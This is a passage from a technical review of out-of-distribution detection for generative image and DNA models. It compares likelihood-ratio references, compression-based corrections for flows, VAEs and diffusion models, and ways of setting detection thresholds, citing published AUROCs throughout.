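A trained network avoids both problems because it has already learned the general statistics of the data. Its negative log-likelihood can replace the compressed length in S, so no file is needed. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem treat compressors and such networks as one family because the entropy of the input cancels in both cases. As with a compressor, the network's fit must not worsen more than the model's when the data become unfamiliar.

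### A background model trained on corrupted data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built their reference model from in-distribution data alone. They corrupted the training inputs by replacing the value at each position with a random one with probability μ, then trained a second network with the same architecture as the first on the results. The corruption is meant to destroy the meaningful content and leave general statistics, such as the amount of empty background.

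They reason that an input x has a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, which are independent. The model's probability is then p(x_B) · p(x_S), and the background network's is p_b(x_B) · p_b(x_S). If both networks predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel in the ratio:

log [p(x) / p_b(x)] ≈ log p(x_S) − log p_b(x_S)

Low values indicate OOD data. Reversing the sign and dividing by d gives S with the background network in place of the compressor.

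For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. Using the ratio instead raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.973, and adding a penalty on large weights in the background network raised it to 0.994. Maps of individual pixels showed that the black background dominated the likelihood, while the ratio depended mostly on the garment or digit. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931.

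Their main experiment concerned bacterial DNA, where a classifier may be given sequences from species that were undiscovered when it was trained. The in-distribution data came from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011, and the OOD test data from 60 groups first discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a 250-letter fragment depended heavily on its share of G and C. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of that share and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The gain is modest, but an ordinary compressor would probably not have helped here.

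Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate μ and the strength of the weight penalty on a separate OOD dataset: images of letters for FashionMNIST, greyscale copies of the images for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for DNA. The AUROC on the letter images ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across the nine combinations they tried, although they describe the settings as easy to tune. When they instead tuned on slightly corrupted FashionMNIST images, which required no real OOD data, the final AUROC on MNIST was still 0.958.

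The results are much less dependable without tuning for each dataset. Kim and Yoon repeated the method with a residual flow and a corruption rate of 0.2 throughout. It beat PNG on SVHN for a model trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.794. For models trained on CelebA, it scored 0.446 on SVHN and 0.183 on CIFAR-10, where PNG scored 0.800 and 0.574. For a model trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.979 and the ratio had 0.087. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) also found no form of corruption that worked on all the datasets it tested.

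The background model also doubles the computing time, and each new in-distribution dataset needs its own.

### A general image model

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a general reference model on a million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of 32×32 photographs gathered from the internet. They then continued training a copy of this model on the in-distribution data and took the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. The next table gives the AUROC of a Glow model with different references. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

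| Training data | OOD data | No reference | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| Mean of nine pairs | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 |

The general Glow beat PNG on all nine pairs. The first row matters most for a user who does not know what kind of OOD data to expect. In that row, the likelihood already worked without correction, PNG made detection worse, and the general Glow made it perfect.

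The last column confirms on real data that a better code can be a worse reference. PixelCNN++ encodes photographs in fewer bits than Glow, but Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the saving was much larger on the CIFAR datasets than on SVHN. Subtracting its code length therefore raised the scores of familiar images most, as compressor B did in the small example. They recommend using the same architecture for the model and the reference, so that both have the same weaknesses. When PixelCNN++ was the in-distribution model, the choice of reference mattered less, with a mean AUROC of 0.870 for a PixelCNN++ reference and 0.862 for Glow.

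Starting the in-distribution model from the general one also helped. For CIFAR-100, this gave about 6% better detection than training on CIFAR-100 alone for twice as long. The two models are very similar. The general Glow needs 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and the specialized one 3.36, a difference of about 150 bits per image. Most of the likelihood evidently reflects features common to all photographs, and detection depends on the small remainder.

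CIFAR-10 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the reference may have trained on some in-distribution images. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that removing them hardly changed the code lengths. They also tested the general model on brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as the in-distribution data and three other types as OOD. Using the photograph model as the reference raised the AUROC from 0.533 for the likelihood alone to 0.683, and using a reference from the same field, trained on all four types of scan, raised it to 0.783.

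They also trained the in-distribution model to give low likelihoods to the general images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, this raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.986 against SVHN and from 0.668 to 0.845 against CIFAR-100. This training uses the general images as examples of anomalies, which the original correction does not require.

Training the general model takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and the same model can serve as the reference for any in-distribution dataset of the same kind. The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels, so a new user would have to train on another broad collection.

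### A model of local patterns

If local pixel patterns cause the problem, the most direct reference is a model that can learn only those patterns. Zhang and colleagues, whose compression rates appear in the worked cases, built a model that predicts each pixel only from pixels that come earlier in the image, up to h rows above and h columns to either side. With h = 3, it can learn textures and edges but not the shape of a face or a car. It trains on the same images as the full model, so it needs no corrupted data or second set of images.

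One approach uses a local model as the reference and assumes that the full model's probability is proportional to the product of a local part and a non-local part. Dividing the full model's probability by the local model's then leaves the non-local part, up to a constant. A low ratio means that the image lacks the large-scale structure of the training data.

Published code lengths for models trained on CIFAR-10 let us compare this reference with FLIF. All figures are averages in bits per dimension.

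| Dataset | Full model | Local model | Score with local model | Score with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | −0.13 | −1.07 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | −0.02 | −1.11 |

On familiar images, the full model saves 0.13 bits by using long-range structure. On unfamiliar images it saves almost nothing, so both OOD datasets score higher than CIFAR-10. With FLIF, CelebA scored lower than CIFAR-10. The FashionMNIST results are similar, with average scores of −0.11 for FashionMNIST, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.04 for KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

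The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is larger with FLIF, at 0.27 bits against 0.13. But the AUROC also depends on how widely the scores vary within each dataset, so the larger gap does not make FLIF the better detector. Two networks with similar designs and the same training images should make similar errors, which would keep this variation small. Zhang and colleagues plot the ratios for two dataset pairs and find that most in-distribution images have higher ratios than the OOD ones. They report the best results at the time among unsupervised detection methods that use no additional data.

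The only new setting is h. As h grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio becomes the same for every image. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the average gap shrinks from 0.35 bits at h = 1 to 0.12 at h = 3 and 0.09 at h = 5. The h with the largest average gap is not necessarily the best choice, because the variation matters too.

Using the local model requires a second network, though a small one. All its layers after the first process one pixel position at a time. Zhang and colleagues also turned the local model into a working lossless compressor, and *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* (2022) notes that it can handle images of any size. Trained only on CIFAR-10, the local model needs 0.8 fewer bits per dimension than FLIF on SVHN and 1.1 fewer on CelebA. It could therefore replace an image format when a user wants a single general-purpose reference for photographs.

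### Large pretrained networks

A large pretrained generative model could replace the general image model and save days of computation. However, PixelCNN++ failed as a reference for Glow, which is a reason for caution. A much stronger model of a different design might improve most on the familiar images and so reverse the scores. A user would have to check for this on several OOD datasets, including ones where the likelihood already works.

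A pretrained network can also detect OOD images without a likelihood. Kim and Yoon used a similarity measure to set the strength of their noise. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, that measure alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 on SVHN and 0.989 on CelebA, compared with 0.794 and 0.625 for the PNG correction. For ordinary photographs, a user with access to such a network has little reason to prefer a compressor. The case for the correction is stronger when no pretrained network suits the data but a good compressor does.

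## Using the correction with autoencoders, flows and diffusion models

A compressor encodes an image's integer pixel values, so the model's term in S must be the number of bits needed to encode the same values. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ gives this directly because it assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values of a pixel. A flow gives a density, a VAE gives a bound, and most diffusion software reports a training loss. Users have to convert each of these to a code length before subtracting a file size.

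### Flows: from density to probability

Unlike a probability, a density has no upper limit. A flow trained on integer pixel values could assign ever higher density to each integer, and its negative log-density would fall below zero, although a file's length cannot be negative. Dequantization prevents this by adding uniform noise to the pixels, which spreads each value over the whole gap to the next.

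Let x be an image with values from 0 to 255, and let u be noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for every value. The points x + u fill a cube of volume 1, and the cubes of different images do not overlap. The average density over a cube is therefore a proper probability for the image:

P(x) = average of p(x + u) over u

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

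average of −log₂ p(x + u) ≥ −log₂ P(x)

The left side is the value computed with the flow, and the right side is the code length required for S. This is the single-image form of the bound by Theis and colleagues. For example, if a pixel value has a density of 0.2 over half of its gap and 0.05 over the other half, its probability is 0.125, which corresponds to exactly 3 bits, but its average negative log-density is 3.32 bits.

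The bound holds for the average over the noise, not for each draw. In the example, a single draw gives either 2.32 or 4.32 bits. Schirrmeister and colleagues add a fixed half-step instead of noise, which evaluates the density at the centre of the cube. This gives nearly the right probability if the density hardly changes within the cube, but it no longer guarantees a bound. Osada and colleagues use the same approximation to relate densities to file sizes.

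Flows seldom receive pixels on the 0 to 255 scale, and rescaling changes the density. If Δ is the distance between neighbouring pixel values in the flow's units and y is the rescaled, noisy image, then

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(y) / d − log₂ Δ

| Scale of the flow's input | Δ | Bits per dimension to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/256 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/128 | 7 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 1/64 | 6 |
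| 0 to 1, after reducing pixels to 5 bits | 1/32 | 5 |

The noise must be Δ wide, and in the last case the compressor must also receive the 5-bit image. Omitting the added constant shifts all scores equally, so the AUROC stays the same, but a cutoff at zero becomes meaningless. The omission changes the ranking if images are scaled differently, for example when each is divided by its own contrast.

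Integer discrete flows need no conversion. They map whole numbers to whole numbers and give probabilities directly.

### Autoencoders: a bound with a variable gap

For an image x, a VAE computes

ELBO(x) = average of log₂ p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the hidden code, p(z) is the distribution of codes that the model assumes before it receives an image, and q(z | x) is the encoder's estimate of which codes fit x. The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, and the second is the cost of specifying the code. The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by

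log₂ p(x) − ELBO(x) = KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

where p(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the decoder really implies for x.

Using −ELBO in S adds this gap to the score. The gap is probably larger on unfamiliar images, because training shrinks it only on familiar ones. A larger gap would help detection, but it isn't guaranteed.

The importance-weighted bound is tighter but takes more computation. It averages the ratio p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) over several codes drawn from q(z | x) before taking the logarithm. If two draws give ratios of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴, averaging the logarithms gives a code length of 12 bits, while averaging the ratios first gives 10.9.

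In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) used the gap itself as a detection score. They kept the decoder fixed, optimized the encoder for 100 steps on the single test image, and measured how much the bound improved. It should improve little for a familiar image. They compared this score with the compression correction, using VAEs whose decoders assign a probability to each of a pixel's 256 possible values. The table shows some of the AUROCs, including those for LSUN scenes and the handwritten characters of KMNIST.

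| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | PNG correction | JPEG2000 correction | Likelihood Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.988 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST | Noise | 1.000 | 0.453 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.714 |
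| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.315 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.924 |

The correction beat Likelihood Regret on SVHN, the case it was designed for, and needs no optimization for each image. It failed badly on noise and lost most of the signal when the training data were simpler than the OOD data.

Xiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the narrow range of a VAE's likelihoods. Their VAE encoded SVHN in 0.49 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, whereas their Glow model used 1.40 fewer. Compressed file sizes vary as much for the VAE as for Glow, so subtracting them at full weight overcorrects the VAE's likelihoods. Simple OOD images then become easy to detect, but complex ones are mistaken for in-distribution images.

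The noise result fits this account. The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 used 4.12 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 5.98 for noise. Subtracting the PNG lengths, about 5.87 bits for CIFAR-10 and at least 8 for noise, gives average scores of −1.75 and at most −2.02, so noise looks more familiar than the training data.

But 5.98 bits cannot be a valid average code length for noise with an entropy of 8 bits per value. A valid code would give noise a score near zero or higher, far above −1.75. So either the VAE's likelihoods or the noise images must differ from their description. In the same comparison, the 7.71 bits for noise under a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST is also too low. The noise failure is therefore weak evidence against subtracting a file size from a valid code length.

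The failure on CIFAR-10 images after training on SVHN is harder to dismiss because it is not confined to VAEs. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with Glow and obtained an AUROC of 0.518.

### How the decoder's output distribution adds its own bias

Many VAEs have a simpler output than 256 separate probabilities. A Bernoulli output, designed for black-and-white images, treats a pixel's brightness v, between 0 and 1, as if it were a probability. If the decoder reconstructs the brightness as r, the pixel contributes

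v log₂ r + (1 − v) log₂ (1 − r)

Even with a perfect reconstruction, r = v, this formula gives 0 for a black or white pixel and −1 bit for a mid-grey one. Over 3,072 values, a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey image therefore scores 3,072 bits worse than a black one. Both images compress to nearly the same length, so subtracting L(x) does not remove this bias. The formula also does not give the probability of an 8-bit pixel value, so the result is not a code length for the compressor's input.

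*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan et al., 2021) measured a similar bias with the continuous Bernoulli, a version of the Bernoulli that is a proper density for brightness. It also found the bias with the 256-way output, which in theory has none. In practice, the decoder spreads some probability over values close to the right one. Near 0 and 255 it can spread on only one side, so more of the probability lands on the right value.

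Their remedy is also a subtraction:

corrected log p(x) = log p(x) − log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction of x

For the 256-way output, they replace the second term with the average probability that the decoder gives to each correct pixel value in the training images. The decoder thus supplies the reference that a compressor supplies in S. This reference is a sum of separate contributions from the pixels, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. Shuffling makes a PNG file much larger, however, so the two corrections remove different biases.

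Chauhan and colleagues also stretch the contrast of every image, mapping its 5th percentile of brightness to 0 and its 95th to 1. With both steps, the AUROCs of a VAE trained on CelebA rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 across all the OOD datasets except noise. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST now detected MNIST perfectly. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected AUROCs were only 0.37–0.66, again excluding noise.

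Another group used the PNG correction as a baseline for its own method. The correction did relatively poorly with the VAE trained on FashionMNIST, but it beat the group's method at detecting SVHN with the VAE trained on CelebA. It also worked well at detecting SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, and much less well at detecting CIFAR-10 after training on SVHN. Xiao and colleagues had found the same, but the two groups used nearly identical networks, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. The correction's performance on noise deteriorated for three of the training sets.

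The comparison does not isolate the value of the new correction. Chauhan and colleagues stretched the contrast for their own method, which they found essential for photographs, but they mention no such step for the PNG baseline. Their VAE also had 20 hidden dimensions, compared with 100 for the baseline. A fairer test would give the same stretched images to both the VAE and the compressor. The correction and the stretching seem useful in other methods too, since Umapathi and colleagues had to add both before applying their rotations and rearrangements to VAEs.

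Neither correction addresses a VAE's sensitivity to position. Shifting images of traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, with the edges wrapped around, consistently lowered their corrected likelihoods. Such a shift should barely change the size of the compressed file, so S would probably raise false alarms on the shifted signs too. Chauhan and colleagues therefore recommend VAEs for images with a fixed layout, such as retinal scans.

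A VAE used for the subtraction should have a 256-way output or another distribution over discrete pixel values. The importance-weighted bound is preferable to the ELBO if the user has enough compute. Chauhan and colleagues averaged 100 draws per image.

### Diffusion models: comparing errors at different noise levels

The network in a diffusion model receives an image with a known amount of added noise and predicts that noise. The main part of the model's ELBO is a sum of squared prediction errors over all noise levels, with weights that depend on how quickly the noise increases. Training usually drops these weights, so the loss is no longer a number of bits, and subtracting a file size from it has no clear meaning. To compute S, a user can restore the weights and the remaining terms of the ELBO. The user can instead solve the differential equation that Järve and colleagues solve, but this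 gives a density, which needs the same conversion as a flow's.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, avoid the compressor altogether. When an image contains only a little noise, the network can separate the noise from a simple image easily, whether or not the image is familiar. Under heavy noise, only coarse structure survives, and the network has to rely more on what it learned from the training data. The errors at low noise levels can therefore serve as the measure of complexity. The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio is

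CCLR = E(0 to k) − E(0 to T)

where E is the average weighted error over a range of noise levels, T is the highest level and k is a chosen cutoff. Low values indicate OOD data, so the counterpart of S is the same difference with its sign reversed. Splitting the full average at k gives

E(0 to T) − E(0 to k) = (1 − k/T) · [E(k to T) − E(0 to k)]

The score thus compares the errors under heavy noise with those under light noise. An invented example with k = T/2 shows the effect.

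| Image | Error, light noise | Error, heavy noise | Full average | Full average minus light-noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, detailed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Unfamiliar, simple | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The full average ranks the simple image as more familiar, and the difference corrects the order.

Despite its name, the CCLR is not strictly a ratio of likelihoods, because Goodier and Campbell use absolute errors instead of squared ones and weights that rise linearly from 0.5 to 1.5 with the noise level. Neither term is a code length, so their difference can't be interpreted in bits, but it only has to rank images correctly.

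The method also takes more computation than compressing a file. The network processes 100 copies of each image at evenly spaced noise levels, then does this T/k more times to collect enough errors below the cutoff. The total is 300 evaluations per image at k/T = 1/2 and 2,100 at k/T = 1/20.

Goodier and Campbell tested 1,000 images from each dataset and obtained these AUROCs:

| Score | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN |
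|---|---|---|
| Full loss, uncorrected | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| CCLR, k/T = 1/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| CCLR, k/T = 1/3 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| CCLR, k/T = 1/5 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| CCLR, k/T = 1/10 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| CCLR, k/T = 1/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

For FashionMNIST, the loss curves agree with the proposed mechanism. MNIST digits have lower errors than the training data at low noise levels and higher errors at high ones, so the difference should separate the two datasets in the intended direction. The result depends little on the cutoff.

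The AUROC of 0.941 for the uncorrected loss on SVHN is suspicious. Goodier and Campbell call it surprisingly good, but their loss curves for the same model show higher average losses for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN across the noise levels. If a high loss marks an image as OOD, the AUROC should be below 0.5. Reversing the ranking turns 0.941 into 0.059, close to the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues measured for the likelihoods of Glow and PixelCNN++. Goodier and Campbell probably counted low losses as OOD, although their paper does not specify the direction.

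If only the baseline has the wrong sign, the AUROC on SVHN actually improves from 0.059 to 0.964, far more than the improvement shown in the table. If the corrected scores also have the wrong sign, the method ranks this pair backwards. The loss curves don't show which is the case, because SVHN has lower errors under both light and heavy noise. Anyone repeating the experiment should choose the direction of the score in advance and include the reverse pairs, for which Goodier and Campbell report no AUROCs.

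### Compressed length as one feature among several

The overcorrection in VAEs suggests that a fixed weight of 1 is too rigid. Two groups gave the compressed length and a flow's output to a second detector instead of looking for a better weight. The detector learns which combinations of the two are normal.

*Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* (Ahmadian and Lindsten, 2021) describes each image by log p(z), the log-density of the flow's latent vector, and the size of the image's FLIF file. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns the boundary of a single class, then scores how similar a new image's pair of numbers is to the pairs from 3,000 familiar images.

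The method replaces the determinant term of the log-likelihood with file size, a rough measure of how much volume similar images occupy. This makes it faster for flows such as iResNet and ResFlow, which can only approximate the determinant. Approximating it took 209 and 378 milliseconds for the two models tested, while FLIF compression took about 13 milliseconds per image.

| Model and training data | OOD data | Likelihood | S | One-class SVM |
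|---|---|---|---|---|
| iResNet, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| iResNet, FashionMNIST | Same images upside down | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ResFlow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| ResFlow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

On SVHN, the second detector clearly beats the subtraction. With Glow, the SVM reached 0.88 using file size alone, as much as S achieved with the whole model, and 0.64 using log p(z) alone. Compressed length alone did far worse than chance on this pair in Serrà and colleagues' tests because they flagged only large files, while the SVM also flags unusually small ones.

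Much of the gain may come from the second detector rather than the compressor. An earlier method, Density of States, gives an SVM the log-likelihood and its two components, but no file size. In Ahmadian and Lindsten's tests, this method reached 0.95 on SVHN with Glow and 0.94 with ResFlow.

Osada and colleagues use the same two quantities, but with JPEG2000 instead of FLIF and a Gaussian mixture instead of an SVM. For models trained on CIFAR-10, they compared it with the subtraction:

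| OOD data | S | Mixture, Glow | Mixture, ResFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CelebA | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| LSUN, living rooms | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The mixture keeps most of the benefit on SVHN and does much better on photographs. But Serrà and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.875 on TinyImageNet with Glow and JPEG2000, so comparing against the baseline of 0.36 may overstate the advantage. The mixture can also fail. With iResNet, its AUROC was 0.11 on noise averaged over blocks four pixels wide.

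Osada and colleagues' experiment with PixelCNN++ has a similar problem of direction. Using plain likelihood, they report AUROCs of 0.83 on SVHN, 0.14 on CelebA and 1.00 on single-colour images. These values would be expected if high likelihood counted as OOD. If low likelihood counts as OOD, as is usual, they become 0.17, 0.86 and 0.00. The mixture's 0.95 on SVHN is then a larger improvement than they report, but its 0.76 on CelebA is worse than likelihood alone.

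A second detector can fit a curved relationship between file size and likelihood, and it does not require one bit of file size to cancel one bit of the model's code length. It can learn which combinations of the two are normal from in-distribution data alone. The best weight for a subtraction cannot be learned from that data alone, because it depends on where the OOD images lie.

The user has to set aside familiar images to fit the detector and choose settings such as the width of the SVM's kernel or the number of Gaussians. The score is also no longer a likelihood ratio, and the user has to refit the detector after changing the compressor. The detector may flag a familiar photograph with an unusually plain background because its file is small, whereas S would offset the small file against the photograph's high likelihood. Unfamiliar images with ordinary values of both features remain hard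 to detect, as the AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.57 on CIFAR-100 show.

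## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

A detector in use needs a rule for turning the score S into an alarm. Serrà and colleagues describe four ways to use the score: rank the inputs, flag every input with S above zero, set a cutoff at a quantile of the in-distribution scores, or tune a cutoff on known OOD data. They use no cutoff in their experiments and report AUROCs.

### Ranking inputs

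A user can sort a batch of new inputs by S and review the highest few by hand. This suits a team with time for a fixed number of images a day. But some inputs will rank highest in any batch, so the user can't tell from the ranking alone whether the batch contains anything unfamiliar.

A detector with a good AUROC can still give its highest scores to familiar images. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, *The Signal in the Noise* shows the 150 highest-scoring images from the combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets under two methods. Density of States had an AUROC of 0.80 on this pair, and a typicality test, which flags likelihoods far from the training average in either direction, had 0.79. CIFAR-10 images dominated the top 150 for both. The paper doesn't show the top images for S, whose AUROC was about the same, so anyone who plans to rank by S should check them first.

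### Is zero a natural cutoff?

Interpreting S as a likelihood ratio gives a natural cutoff of zero, which requires no data to set. With this cutoff, the detector flags an unfamiliar image only if the trained model uses more bits to encode it than the compressor does.

Published code lengths show how often this happens. In the clearest case, from *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression*, a flow trained on ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs at 32×32) encodes CIFAR-10 in 3.60 bits per dimension, compared with 4.37 for FLIF, 5.20 for JPEG2000 and 5.89 for PNG. The other rows of the table use rates from Zhang and colleagues for Bit-Swap and HiLLoC, two compressors built on VAEs.

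| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Model's code length | Average S with FLIF | Average S with PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer discrete flow, ImageNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 3.60 | −0.77 | −2.29 |
| Bit-Swap, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.82 | −0.62 | −2.80 |
| Bit-Swap, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 5.37 | 0.85 | −1.21 |
| HiLLoC, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.54 | −0.90 | −3.08 |
| HiLLoC, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 4.89 | 0.37 | −1.69 |

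With PNG, every average is more than one bit below zero, so the zero rule would probably miss most of these photographs. With FLIF, only the two ImageNet32 averages are positive, and the one for HiLLoC is doubtful because it depends on a FLIF rate of 4.52 bits for ImageNet32. The paper on integer discrete flows gives 5.09, which would make the average −0.20.

A detector can miss the zero cutoff and still rank datasets correctly. With FLIF, the integer discrete flow averages −0.91 on its own ImageNet32 data, and CIFAR-10 correctly scores 0.14 higher. With PNG, the in-distribution average is −2.24, and CIFAR-10 scores slightly lower.

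Zero works better as a second, stricter threshold. If the model is accurate, familiar inputs almost never score above zero, so any input that does is worth checking. This threshold is most likely to catch flat colours and pure noise.

### A quantile of in-distribution scores

A quantile sets the false-alarm rate directly and needs no OOD data. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain how to do this with a finite sample. The user scores n held-out in-distribution images and computes, for each new input x,

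p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above S(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags x if p(x) is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. Their printed formula has the inequality the other way round. Applied to S, that version would flag the most familiar-looking inputs.

With n = 1,000 and a rate of 5%, (1 + count) / 1,001 must be at most 0.05, so the count can be at most 49. The detector therefore flags any input that scores above the 50th-highest held-out score. Averaged over all possible held-out sets, the false-alarm rate is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

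The true false-alarm rate varies with the choice of held-out set. With 1,000 held-out images and the 50th-highest score as the cutoff, it follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of held-out sets. With 10,000 images, that range narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. Novello and colleagues checked the theory on 53 separate sets of 10,000 SVHN images, and the measured rates closely matched the predicted distribution. A user with 1,000 images who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the true rate below 5% can use the 39th-highest score as the cutoff instead.

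A poor generative model makes the detector miss more OOD inputs, but this guarantee on the false-alarm rate still holds. The guarantee requires future familiar inputs to come from the same source as the held-out images, so the user should recalibrate after changing the camera, the resizing or the compressor.

Serrà and colleagues suggest taking the quantile over the training set, which is risky because a model usually fits its training images better than new ones. Their Glow model gave a held-out CIFAR-10 image a higher S than a training image 61.8% of the time. If both sets of scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a cutoff that flags 5% of the training images would flag about 11% of held-out ones. With PixelCNN++, the held-out image scored higher 51.4% of the time, and the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%.

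Held-out images are no longer useful for calibration once the user has used them to choose a compressor or a weight. *The Signal in the Noise* fits its score to in-distribution data, so it splits these data into one part for fitting and another for setting the threshold.

### Tuning on known OOD data

With examples of OOD data, the user can choose a cutoff that gives a desired rate of false alarms or missed detections. The rate of missed detections applies only to that kind of data. For example, a cutoff of zero, tuned on constant grey images, would miss the average SVHN image, which scored −0.54 with Glow and FLIF. Tuning is most useful when the user knows which failure to expect, such as a lens cap left on a camera.

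### Why most alarms can be false

The AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and FPR is the false-alarm rate. S with Glow and FLIF has an AUROC of 0.95 on SVHN. If we again assume that the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with this AUROC catches 75% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the result for 100,000 inputs.

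| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37,600 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 7,520 | 4,500 | 63% |
| 1% | 752 | 4,950 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |

If one input in a thousand is OOD, more than 98% of the alarms are false. For 100,000 inputs, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms, but the detector then catches only 22 of the 100 OOD inputs, so about four out of five alarms are still false.

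This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they contain so many OOD inputs. In the combined test sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 72% of the images come from SVHN. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, notes that having many OOD samples raises precision, whereas models in clinical use mostly receive in-distribution data. Anyone who reports precision should therefore state the mix of inputs, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) does with its ratio of one OOD example to five in-distribution ones.

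Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault of the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the curve can mislead readers when one class is rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues that the curve should not depend on the class balance. In its example, the same point on a curve gives a precision of 0.87 when there are nine negatives for each positive and 0.39 when there are 99. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the AUROC is suitable for comparing scores, while whether to deploy a detector should depend on precision at the expected share of OOD inputs.

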